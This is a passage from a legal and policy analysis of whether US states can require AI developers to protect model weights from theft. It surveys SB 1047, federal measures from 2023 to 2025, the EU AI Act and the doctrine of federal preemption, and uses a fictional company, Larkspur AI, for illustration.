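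Other federal proposals differ on how much to leave to the states. Three House members outlined a SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 that includes emergency powers to stop dangerous models. One of them, Representative Jacobs, described it as a minimum that states could exceed, Bureau of AI reports. A bipartisan bill from June would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, with a three-year limit, according to ArcaMax. A state duty to build an off switch before training begins looks like a regulation of development, so the June bill could block it.

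Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the new Congress meets in January. Becerra also takes office in January and plans to begin work on California's version then.

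## Federal measures in 2023 and 2024, and why none required protection

A state duty to protect weights adds little if developers already have a federal one. The federal government addressed the security of weights five times between July 2023 and October 2024, and older laws on espionage and government contracts are also relevant. Some of these measures were binding, but none imposed a general duty on private developers to secure their weights.

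### The promises of July 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. The third, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Each company would limit access to employees who needed it for their jobs, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment.

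Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, and Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, had already warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal the leading companies' models, according to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said the government had briefed the companies on cybersecurity.

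The promise to protect against insiders went further than RAND's SL2, which does not cover them. But the promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, so a company could have left GPT-4 badly guarded without breaking them. For insider protection, the companies also used a commercial standard, the protection they gave their own most valuable trade secrets. The invented company Larkspur AI could have met that standard and still spent less on security than the country needed.

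The commitments set no penalty for companies that broke them. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them only until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

### A duty to report

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Secretary of Commerce, in section 4.2, to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report on their security. The term meant large general-purpose models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that SB 1047 later adopted. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological data.

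Developers had to report who owned and held the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to describe how they defended training against sophisticated attackers and share the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Section 4.2 required only reporting, so a company with weak security could comply by describing it truthfully.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September, while SB 1047 was waiting for Newsom's decision, BIS proposed in the Federal Register to make the reports regular (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). A company that planned to train a model above the threshold within six months would notify BIS each quarter and then have 30 days to answer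 its questions, which had to cover the protection of weights. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned in its summary, *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, that companies that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties.

The burden was light. BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and estimated that the work would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

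BIS's proposed rule would have been a poor way for the federal government to learn of a theft, because it set no deadline for reporting one. Suppose Larkspur answers the spring questions in early May and discovers a week later that a foreign intelligence service has copied its weights. Its next notification would be due on 15 July, and its next answers might not arrive until August. SB 1047 would have given Larkspur 72 hours to tell California's Attorney General. State officials could therefore have known about the theft months before federal officials, unless the company or the state chose to tell them sooner.

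BIS regarded the reports as a basis for further action. It wanted to know which models were secure enough for use in defence products, and whether the government needed to invest in safeguards against theft by foreign adversaries. But the rule was still a proposal at the end of 2024. President Trump rescinded the order behind it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

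### Draft guidance and a memorandum to agencies

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published as draft guidance in July 2024, gave the most detailed federal advice on theft. One of its seven objectives is to manage the risk of model theft. Gandhi cited this draft against Lofgren.

The Institute advised developers to assess the risk of theft before building a more capable model, by combining estimates of how dangerous the model's abilities would be and how likely someone was to steal it. If the risk exceeded what developers were prepared to accept, they should "adjust or halt further development" until they had dealt with the risk of theft. The Institute also recommended limiting employees' access to the weights, blocking large transfers of data, and hiring testers to attack the company's defences.

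The advice to halt development was stricter than anything SB 1047 expressly said about theft, but the Institute described its practices as suggestions and let each company decide how much risk was acceptable. When it issued a second draft in January 2025, NIST still described the contents as "voluntary best practices". Lofgren had objected that California was legislating before federal guidance existed. Waiting would have given the state a better standard to refer to, but it would not have created a federal duty to meet it.

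On 24 October 2024, less than four weeks after Newsom's veto, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It contains this period's clearest official statement of the threat: foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI research. Their listed methods include using insiders and advanced cyber espionage. Biden made it national policy to protect the AI industry's intellectual property and infrastructure from foreign intelligence services.

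President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI gave federal agencies the work of protecting American AI from foreign threats. Intelligence officials had to check whether their priorities covered those threats. Within 180 days, they also had to identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could most plausibly disrupt or compromise, and agencies then had to reduce those risks. The committee that screens foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would reveal proprietary AI techniques. Companies could receive government help where necessary, and testing of their models by the AI Safety Institute remained voluntary.

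Only the federal government can do these tasks well, but they do not cover the company's own security. If intelligence officials learned that a foreign service was targeting Larkspur's contractors, they could warn Larkspur and offer help, but the memorandum gave them no power to make Larkspur close the contractors' accounts. The public record is incomplete because the memorandum has a classified annex, but a secret instruction to agencies could hardly have imposed a general duty on private companies.

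The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, welcomed the memorandum as progress four days after its release. Its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) also urged the government to move "from voluntary commitments toward compulsory requirements".

### Espionage law and federal contracts

Federal law does punish people who steal weights. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, anyone who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, under this law. A closed model's weights fit the definition of a trade secret well, since they are valuable partly because competitors do not have them. Since 2016, companies have also been able to sue thieves under federal trade-secret law.

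Such laws deter an engineer who lives in California far more than a foreign intelligence officer who stays in their own country. They do give companies one reason to protect their weights. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, so a company that left its weights on an open server might lose its legal protection. But companies need to take these measures only to keep their legal claim against a thief, and they owe the public no duty to do so. A careless company risks only a weaker case against someone it may never be able to bring to court.

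Federal contracts come closer to requiring protection. Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive government information must follow a NIST list of 110 security requirements and report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. A list of 15 basic safeguards applies to federal contractors more widely. Companies that break these rules can lose their contracts.

However, the rules protect the government's information, and a commercial model does not become government information when an agency buys access to it. If Larkspur retrained its model on sensitive Pentagon data, the new weights might fall under the rules, and the original weights would also be protected if they were stored on the same secured computers. Otherwise, Larkspur could comply with its defence contract and still keep its main model on a less secure system.

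In the October 2024 memorandum, Biden took a first step towards broader contract terms. He told defence and intelligence officials to form a working group and recommend changes to the procurement rules, including objective measures of how secure an AI system is. Their 210-day deadline fell in May 2025, four months after he left office.

### What Congress considered

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King did propose a protection duty, in a framework for addressing extreme risks from AI. They suggested a federal body to oversee the most powerful models, whose developers would have to meet cybersecurity standards to keep the models from leaking. The framework outlined legislation but had no legal text.

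The same month, Senator Maria Cantwell and three colleagues introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have given the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law and directed it to develop voluntary standards. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told Wiener that the company supported this bill and two others. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it at the end of July, but the full Senate never voted on it.

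Romney and his colleagues, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, turned their framework into a bill on 19 December 2024. Section 7 of the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) would direct CISA, working with the NSA and NIST, to develop or identify cybersecurity standards for frontier developers "to implement in order to safeguard artificial intelligence model weights". A new office in the Commerce Department would collect reports on whether developers had implemented the standards, and could verify them itself.

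The bill would have created a duty to protect model weights, and in one respect it was better designed than SB 1047. Agencies that study foreign hackers would have written the standard in advance, whereas under SB 1047 a court would have decided afterward what was reasonable. The bill also answered OpenAI's argument that the relevant expertise is federal.

Its definition of a covered model was less satisfactory, because a model had to be "accessible to users in the United States", which suggests that unreleased models fell outside the bill. Yet the definition of a developer included someone who had only begun a training run. A company with one covered model on the market would probably have had to follow the standards, but it is unclear whether the standards would have covered its next, unreleased model, which might be a more valuable target for spies.

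Besides addressing theft, the bill would have given the new office 90 days to review a model before release and the power to block it. Anyone who opposed requiring federal approval for AI models therefore had reason to oppose the whole bill, including the section on securing weights.

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended fifteen days later, on 3 January 2025. Romney left the Senate the same day. Wiener was right to doubt that Congress would act in 2024. The bill without a protection duty passed a committee that year, but the proposal for such a duty became a bill too late to be considered.

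### What the executive branch could have done alone

Without a new law, the administration had to rely on powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the legal research group LawAI, concluded that those powers could not support a full federal system for tracking and licensing advanced models. Several of them could have addressed part of the theft problem, but each had a serious limit.

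| Existing power | What it could have done for weights | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Make developers describe their security and open their premises to inspection | It is a power to gather information |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Direct scarce AI chips to companies that met a security standard | No president has allocated resources this way since the Cold War |
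| Export controls | Require a licence before a company sends weights abroad | They govern transfers that the owner chooses to make |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Make companies that sell to the government secure their own models | A company can give up its federal contracts |
| Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection power | Treat careless security as an unfair business practice | The harm must be to consumers |

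The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct industry for national defence. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has pointed out that Biden relied on the act's information-gathering power, not its core power to compel companies.

Even this drew legal objections. Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, held a hearing on the order on 21 March 2024. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), she calls the use of the act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the act lets the government promote production but not regulate new technologies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also argued that Biden had stretched the act beyond its text and history.

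LawAI found the main legal objections to the order dubious but acknowledged that the order was unusual. Commerce had mostly used section 705 of the Defense Production Act for one-off surveys of an industry, while Biden's order called for reports indefinitely. An order under the same act requiring companies to meet security standards would have been much easier to challenge. A later article in Lawfare called the act an "unlikely stable legal basis" for government review of AI models.

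The limits of the act are a good explanation for why section 4.2 required only reports, but they do not explain why the administration did not use its other powers. Its best option was to set conditions in federal contracts. Courts generally let a president do this if the conditions have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing, and LawAI thought that an order requiring AI safety terms would probably survive a legal challenge. Such terms would have applied only to companies that sell to the government, but these include several leading developers.

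The government could also have helped companies agree on a standard. Under another section of the Defense Production Act, companies that make a voluntary agreement with the President's approval have a defence against antitrust suits. Such an agreement might have eased the competitive problem that RAND's higher security levels create, because no company would have had to adopt the strict controls alone.

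The closest precedent for SB 1047's security duty comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has sued companies for failing to take reasonable care of their customers' data. Most of those companies settled by agreeing to improve their security and accept outside audits. But the theft of a model's weights may not harm any of the developer's customers, and LawAI reports that commentators consider the FTC's power an "awkward tool" for national security risks.

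No agency, therefore, had the power to impose a general duty to protect weights. Romney's bill cites testimony from September 2023 that the government "may lack authorities" to respond to extreme risks from advanced models. But the lack of a general power does not explain why the government imposed no narrower duties. It could have attached security terms to its own purchases in 2024, and in January 2025 BIS used export controls to set rules for weights without a new act of Congress.

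### Habit, competition and a new risk

The federal government has long preferred voluntary cybersecurity standards outside a few sectors. Nuclear plants, electricity companies and banks have had binding rules for years, and pipeline companies became subject to them after a ransomware attack shut down a major fuel line in 2021. For most other companies, the government has relied on advice, such as the Cybersecurity Framework that NIST published in 2014. In 2012 the Senate blocked a bill on the security of critical infrastructure even after its sponsors had made the standards voluntary.

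Biden's executive order followed the same division. In section 4.3, he told officials to turn security guidelines for AI into mandatory rules, where appropriate, for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, businesses that agencies already regulate. A power company might therefore have had to follow security rules when it used an AI model, while the model's developer only had to report how it protected the weights. His instruction suggests that the administration did not object in principle to requiring security from private companies.

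Politicians also feared slowing down American companies. Mace told the hearing that the biggest national security concern about AI was losing the lead to China, and that demands for sensitive data could scare innovators away. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, warned against putting developers in a "regulatory cage" and wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Romney and his colleagues shared some of this concern. Under their bill, Congress would have declared that the government should address extreme risks while ensuring that the industry could keep its advantage over foreign adversaries.

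This fear helps explain why Congress passed no broad AI law, but it explains less well why there was no rule on weights. In their opening statements, Mace and Thierer objected to reporting, testing and general regulation, but neither argued that guarding weights would slow a company down. The October memorandum even cited keeping America's lead as a reason to protect AI companies from foreign spies.

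Mace raised one good objection that directly concerns security. Citing John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, she warned that the government's collection of reports could become a "target list" for foreign spies, and that federal agencies had a poor record of keeping their own data safe. BIS would have held descriptions of the defences of every leading American developer. This is a strong objection to a reporting duty, but a protection duty need not create the same danger, because a company can improve its security without sending anyone the details. SB 1047 would have avoided part of the problem by leaving the full protocols with the developers unless the Attorney General asked for them.

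The risk was also new. RAND published its security levels only in May 2024, and the AI Safety Institute's first draft followed in July, so a regulator in 2023 had no accepted standard to enforce for protecting weights. BIS noted in September 2024 that its threshold of 10^26 operations was still higher than "all or virtually all models in use". On the related question of open release, the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, reported in 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting openly published weights. It recommended that the government gather more evidence and keep the option of restricting them.

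The problem was new, which accounts for a delay of a year or two. But officials knew of the danger, since Nakasone, Fick and Neuberger were discussing it by the summer of 2023. Congress could also have acted without a finished standard by telling an agency to write one, as Romney's bill would have done.

### The European Union's general duty

The European Union (EU) adopted a duty of this kind in 2024, under the same uncertainty that American officials faced. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its preamble lists model theft and accidental leaks among the dangers, and securing the weights as one way to prevent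 them. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The word "adequate" is as vague as SB 1047's "reasonable", but the EU's legislators accepted that vagueness and left experts to work out the details later in a code of practice. The duty to protect weights began to apply in August 2025, and it covers American companies that offer their models in Europe. No American federal law of 2023 or 2024 imposed such a duty on them.

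The EU is in a position similar to California's. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and it passed the AI Act mainly under its power to regulate the single market. It could still require companies to protect their models, because careless security also endangers the public and other businesses.

Article 55 shows that legislators could write a general duty before anyone had settled the technical standard, but not that the duty works. It is also weak evidence that Congress could have passed a similar duty, because the AI Act took more than three years to pass and covers much besides security. European politicians also had less to lose if regulation slowed AI developers down. Thierer told the House hearing that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were American and that it was hard to name a European one.

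### A choice or a gap

Congress may leave an activity unregulated because it wants people to be free to do it, or because it has not yet addressed the subject. The difference matters to the argument for a state law, because California would have been overriding a national decision if the federal government had decided that developers should choose their own security, but filling a gap if the federal government had only failed to act.

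The record of 2023 and 2024 contains no vote against a security duty, and no statement from an agency that it could impose one and had decided not to, which would be the best evidence of a deliberate choice not to require protection. Congress never voted on Romney's proposal. The Senate Commerce Committee's approval of a bill with voluntary standards suggests what could win support that summer, but the committee was not considering Romney's bill and so did not reject it.

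Mace came closest to describing a choice by Congress when she said that it "wisely has not authorized" the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. She presented this restraint as a policy of first doing no harm. But she was speaking about AI regulation in general, and one subcommittee chair cannot speak for Congress. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on her subcommittee, quoted an earlier witness at the same hearing as saying that "Congress must now kick in".

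The administration's statements suggest that the lack of a requirement was a gap rather than a settled decision to leave developers free. In July 2023 it said that managing the risks of AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", and in September 2024 BIS sought information partly to decide what else to do.

The failure to require protection through federal contracts looks more like a choice. Biden had firm legal power over what agencies buy, and his officials had known about the threat since at least the summer of 2023, but he did not order a study of new contract terms until October 2024. Other parts of a very long executive order probably took priority. Nothing in the published measures suggests that he decided companies should be free to protect their weights poorly.

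The lack of a federal protection requirement was therefore mostly a gap, whatever legal weight a court might give it. In August 2024, when OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government was already acting, developers had to report to the government on how they protected their weights. No federal rule set a minimum level of protection, so the fourth premise of the argument for a state duty was correct.

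## Whether a state security duty intrudes on federal power

Opponents who call national security a federal responsibility may be making the legal claim that federal law displaces a state duty to guard model weights, so courts would refuse to enforce it. Or they may be making the policy claim that even a lawful state duty would hinder federal agencies. Lofgren, Eshoo and OpenAI argued mainly about policy in 2024, but only the legal claim could have defeated SB 1047 in court.

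### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. In *express preemption*, Congress explicitly bars states by statute from regulating a subject. In *field preemption*, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left the states no room. The Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision on this ground in 2012 that had made it a state crime for immigrants to fail to carry their federal registration papers. *Conflict preemption* applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law seriously obstructs Congress's goals.

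None of these would have displaced SB 1047's security duty in August 2024. Congress had not told developers how to secure their weights, so it had neither barred state rules on the subject nor occupied the field. Developers' only general federal duty was to report to the Commerce Department. The fictional company Larkspur AI could have secured its weights as California required and then described the same measures to Commerce.

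A federal decision not to require something can sometimes override state law too. In 2000 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit claiming that Honda should have put an airbag in a 1987 car, because the Transportation Department had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices to get a mix of them on the road. Two years later the Court unanimously allowed a suit over a boat engine without a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided not to, but it had never decided that boats were better off without them.

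The federal record on model weights looks much more like the Coast Guard's, because no agency had decided that developers should be free to choose weak security.

### The foreign-affairs cases

A better argument for the opponents comes from foreign affairs, where the Supreme Court has struck down state laws that no federal statute prohibited.

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned an Oregon law that let foreigners inherit property only if they showed, among other things, that their own government would not confiscate it. Oregon judges therefore had to assess the conduct of East Germany and other communist states. The Court held that Oregon had intruded on foreign policy, although the Justice Department had not complained of undue interference.

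In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court considered a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Soon after Massachusetts acted, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the President adjust them as diplomacy required. The Court held that the state law undermined this flexibility.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) looks like the most threatening precedent for SB 1047. California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim on them. President Clinton had negotiated agreements with Germany and other countries that favoured voluntary settlement. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because the state was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves".

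Biden also chose a gentle approach when he asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. But those were promises by American companies about their own conduct, whereas the agreements in *Garamendi* settled a dispute between nations. The Court said in 2008 that such decisions covered a narrow set of circumstances, in which presidents had settled claims against foreign governments or nationals.

Unlike these three state laws, SB 1047 also named no country, and it would have required companies to guard their weights against everyone. A judge might have heard evidence about how foreign hackers work, but would not have had to decide whether a foreign government deserved trust. If California had forbidden Larkspur to sell its model to Chinese customers, the law would have been much more like the Burma boycott.

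Supporters still have to be careful about how they defend such a duty. In 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California struck down a state law helping victims of the Armenian genocide sue insurers. It decided that the law's real purpose was to provide relief for events abroad, which is not a traditional state responsibility. The more supporters present a security duty as a way to stop Chinese spies, the easier it is to argue that California is running its own foreign policy. Weber's argument about adversaries was the best political answer to OpenAI, but in court the state would do better to stress the safety of its own residents. The legislature did this in its findings for SB 1047, which referred to threats to "public safety and security".

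### What the nuclear cases allow

Nuclear power offers a closer comparison, because Congress put a federal commission in charge of its safety and states still kept some power.

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983). It accepted that the state's purpose was economic, since a plant with nowhere to put its waste might become very expensive or have to close. The Court added that Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government, so federal law would have preempted a moratorium based on fear of accidents.

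*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) concerned Virginia's ban on uranium mining. A company that wanted to mine a large deposit argued that the state was really worried about radiation from the later processing, which only the federal government may regulate. The Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. Justice Gorsuch, writing for himself and two others, declined to search for hidden motives and warned against striking down state laws because of "some brooding federal interest". Three more justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that Congress had left mining on private land to the states.

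These decisions help the case for SB 1047 under federal law as it stood in 2024. Virginia could ban uranium mining even though uranium is the raw material of nuclear weapons and so matters to national defence. A challenger has to identify a federal law that displaces the state law.

But both states won because they did not regulate in the area Congress had reserved for the federal government. If Congress had created a similar safety regime for AI, California could not have used this defence for SB 1047, which was openly a safety law. The moratorium survived because of its economic purpose, and a duty to guard weights against spies has no obvious purpose of that kind.

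Opponents can also cite nuclear regulation. Plant owners must defend against saboteurs and thieves, but a federal rule excuses them from designing for attacks by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. The reasoning is that defending the country is the government's job. SB 1047, by contrast, would have made companies take account of attackers who work for foreign states. But the comparison is limited, because the air force can intercept a plane on its way to a reactor, while only the company can control who reads a file on its servers.

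Chemical plant security is a better precedent for a state security duty. In 2005 New Jersey ordered its chemical plants to strengthen their defences against terrorists, before there was a general federal programme. Congress created one the following year, and then made clear that states could keep stricter rules unless they actually conflicted with the federal programme. Congress let the programme lapse in 2023, so a state that had relied entirely on it would have been left without a rule.

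### If Congress or an agency set a standard

Preemption would depend on how Congress wrote the law. If Congress set a minimum standard, California could require more, but a maximum standard would preempt any stricter state duty. If Congress set a standard without mentioning the states, courts would have to determine Congress's purpose.

In 1963 the Supreme Court held that federal rules on avocado maturity did not displace California's. The federal rules, from the 1950s, certified Florida avocados as mature by their size, weight and picking date, while California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil. Growers could meet both by leaving the fruit on the tree a little longer. A developer could similarly meet a federal standard of SL3 and a state standard of SL4 by building to SL4. The result might differ if Congress had chosen SL3 because it wanted companies to move faster than SL4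 allows, since California's duty would then resemble the demand for airbags in the Honda case.

A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject. *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, cites a 2016 appeals court decision that overturned the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to override two states' restrictions on city-owned broadband networks. An agency that wanted to displace a state rule on weights would need a statute that clearly covers AI developers, and Congress has not yet chosen among several pending bills.

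### The clauses meant to avoid a collision

Several clauses of Wiener's bill were meant to avoid conflict with the federal government. The most specific, section 22603(j), made an exception for strict conflicts with a federal contract.

Suppose Larkspur builds a classified system for the Pentagon under a contract that forbids it to show the system's defences to outsiders. The bill would have required Larkspur to give a private auditor unredacted material, but the contract would have prevailed on that point. Larkspur would still have had to secure the weights, because it could do so without revealing how. If the contract had demanded stronger or different protections, the two would have strictly conflicted only if Larkspur could not provide both sets.

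The exception covered only the contracted product and, according to the text in AGORA, applied only to the section on developers. The duties of computing clusters and the protection of whistleblowers had no such exception, although federal secrecy law would still have bound an employee who worked on classified material. The exception would not have helped an agency that disliked California's rules but had no agreement with Larkspur.

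Section 22609 provided that the law would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it. The Supremacy Clause would have had the same effect without this section, but the section was useful because the phrase "to the extent" made clear that courts should remove only the conflicting part. If Congress had banned state audits of AI companies, for example, the duty to secure the weights could have survived. The section gave no legal effect to federal wishes that had not become law, such as a letter from the White House or a president's preference for voluntary promises.

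The guidance clause, section 22603(i), served to prevent conflicts with federal policy. Developers only had to consider guidance from NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, but California's guidance and auditing regulations had to be consistent with that federal guidance, so the state could not have told developers to do the opposite of what NIST recommended. The state also had to consider federal thresholds when it decided which models to cover.

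The guidance clause had gaps that matter for the theft of model weights. It did not name the NSA or CISA, the agencies that know most about foreign hackers, although "other reputable standard-setting organizations" might have covered their published advice. A confidential warning to one company would not have counted as guidance. The clause also named an institute that the Trump administration renamed in 2025, so California would have needed to update the name or leave courts to decide whether the renamed institute counted.

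Section 22608 worked against these efforts by making the bill's duties cumulative, so that they applied on top of any others. If NIST had written a binding standard for model weights, Larkspur could have met it in full and still have had to persuade a California judge that its defences were reasonable. The judge would probably have given the federal standard great weight, but the bill did not require this. Some later state laws deal with this better by accepting compliance with certain federal rules in place of their own.

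### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025, President Trump challenged state AI laws much more broadly in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He complained that 50 regulatory regimes make compliance difficult, that states force ideological bias into models, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He wanted one "minimally burdensome" national standard. The only state law he named was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and he did not mention model weights or their theft.

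The order gave four federal bodies work to do:

| Body | Task |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and deny some broadband money to states that have them |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws |
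| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs |

An executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state statute. The law firm ZwillGen advised companies in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes. Trump acknowledged this by telling his advisers to draft legislation.

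The order threatens publication and reporting duties more than a duty to protect weights. Trump told Commerce to list, at a minimum, laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The FCC and FTC tasks concern the same two subjects. Securing weights doesn't require a company to change its models' outputs or disclose information. If SB 1047 had been in force, the task force could have attacked the bill's requirement to publish safety protocols more easily than its cybersecurity duty.

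A protection duty is still at risk, because Commerce could call any expensive rule onerous. Trump also told his advisers to leave certain subjects to the states in their draft legislation, including child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but the security of developers was not among them.

The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026. Commerce's list was due in March but had still not appeared by 22 June, which also held up the FCC, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. In February, two Republican members of Congress had asked Commerce to include Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act, S&P Global Market Intelligence reports. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, they objected to a patchwork of "conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent" state rules. The RAISE Act covers developers of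 the most powerful models, so listing it could have brought rules on their security into the dispute.

In July, the FTC published a proposed statement that treats a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Whoever is right, the proposal has little to do with model weights. The FTC has sued companies for careless data security, so a state duty to take reasonable care serves the same purpose.

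The task force's best-known case is also about discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer, reports that the department relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, arguing that Colorado's law would make companies take account of race, sex and religion. The state agreed to pause enforcement the day the department joined. The court then blocked enforcement, and Colorado replaced the law in May. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department backed xAI again in August, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images.

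No known federal lawsuit or agency finding has challenged a state provision on weight security. This may be only because the administration preferred to challenge other state laws. The Washington Legal Foundation also points out that a lawsuit can address only one law at a time, and that the Justice Department has a harder task without a private company to bring the case. A developer that sued would have to argue publicly that California had no right to make it protect its own model.

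### Diverging standards

Trump's complaint about 50 regimes is a policy argument that OpenAI and CalChamber had already made against SB 1047. The usual reply is that a developer can satisfy several standards by meeting the strictest, as the avocado growers could. This works well for most security measures. If one state requires two people to approve access to the weights and another requires three, Larkspur can require three everywhere. If one state wants reports within 72 hours and another within 24, it can send them all within 24.

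The reply fails when the states' rules are incompatible. One state might order companies to delete old copies of their weights, because every copy could be stolen, while another orders them to keep the copies for investigators. Larkspur could not obey both. Even when the standards agree, paperwork multiplies, since each state may want its own form, auditor and signature. Companies already face this problem with laws on notifying people of data breaches. California passed the first in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one, with different deadlines and definitions. Businesses manage by paying lawyers to track the differences.

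For frontier models, the patchwork of state laws is smaller than the figure of 50 suggests. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that only 26 of the AI laws enacted that year placed broad requirements on private companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the most ambitious state bills on advanced AI have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have passed. Because the modest laws copy what companies already do, they are unlikely to conflict much, but they may also add little protection.

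A harder objection to answer is that the state with the strictest rule sets the standard for the whole country, and voters elsewhere have no say in it. Larkspur cannot guard its weights to one standard in California and another in Texas, because the files are the same. If California had required SL4, which greatly reduces productivity, it would have limited how fast the whole American industry could work. That is a national decision, and Congress would be right to want to make it. SB 1047 instead required "reasonable" protections, a standard that courts would probably have raised more cautiously.

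This reach beyond a state's borders could also be challenged in court. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down state laws that unduly burden trade between states, even if Congress has passed nothing on the subject. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that some state AI proposals are vulnerable to this doctrine. But a16z concedes that the Supreme Court recently narrowed it. In that 2023 case, the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs bred in cramped conditions, although almost all the pork eaten there comes from other states. A security duty that treats Californian and outside companies alike would probably survive too.

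### Duplicated expertise and badly timed enforcement

OpenAI's warning that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts becomes more serious as more states enforce security duties. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes how eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. If eight states investigated the same theft of weights, each would need people who understood the attack, and Larkspur's security staff would have to answer eight sets of questions while still cleaning up. The states could choose one state to lead, as they often do in consumer cases.

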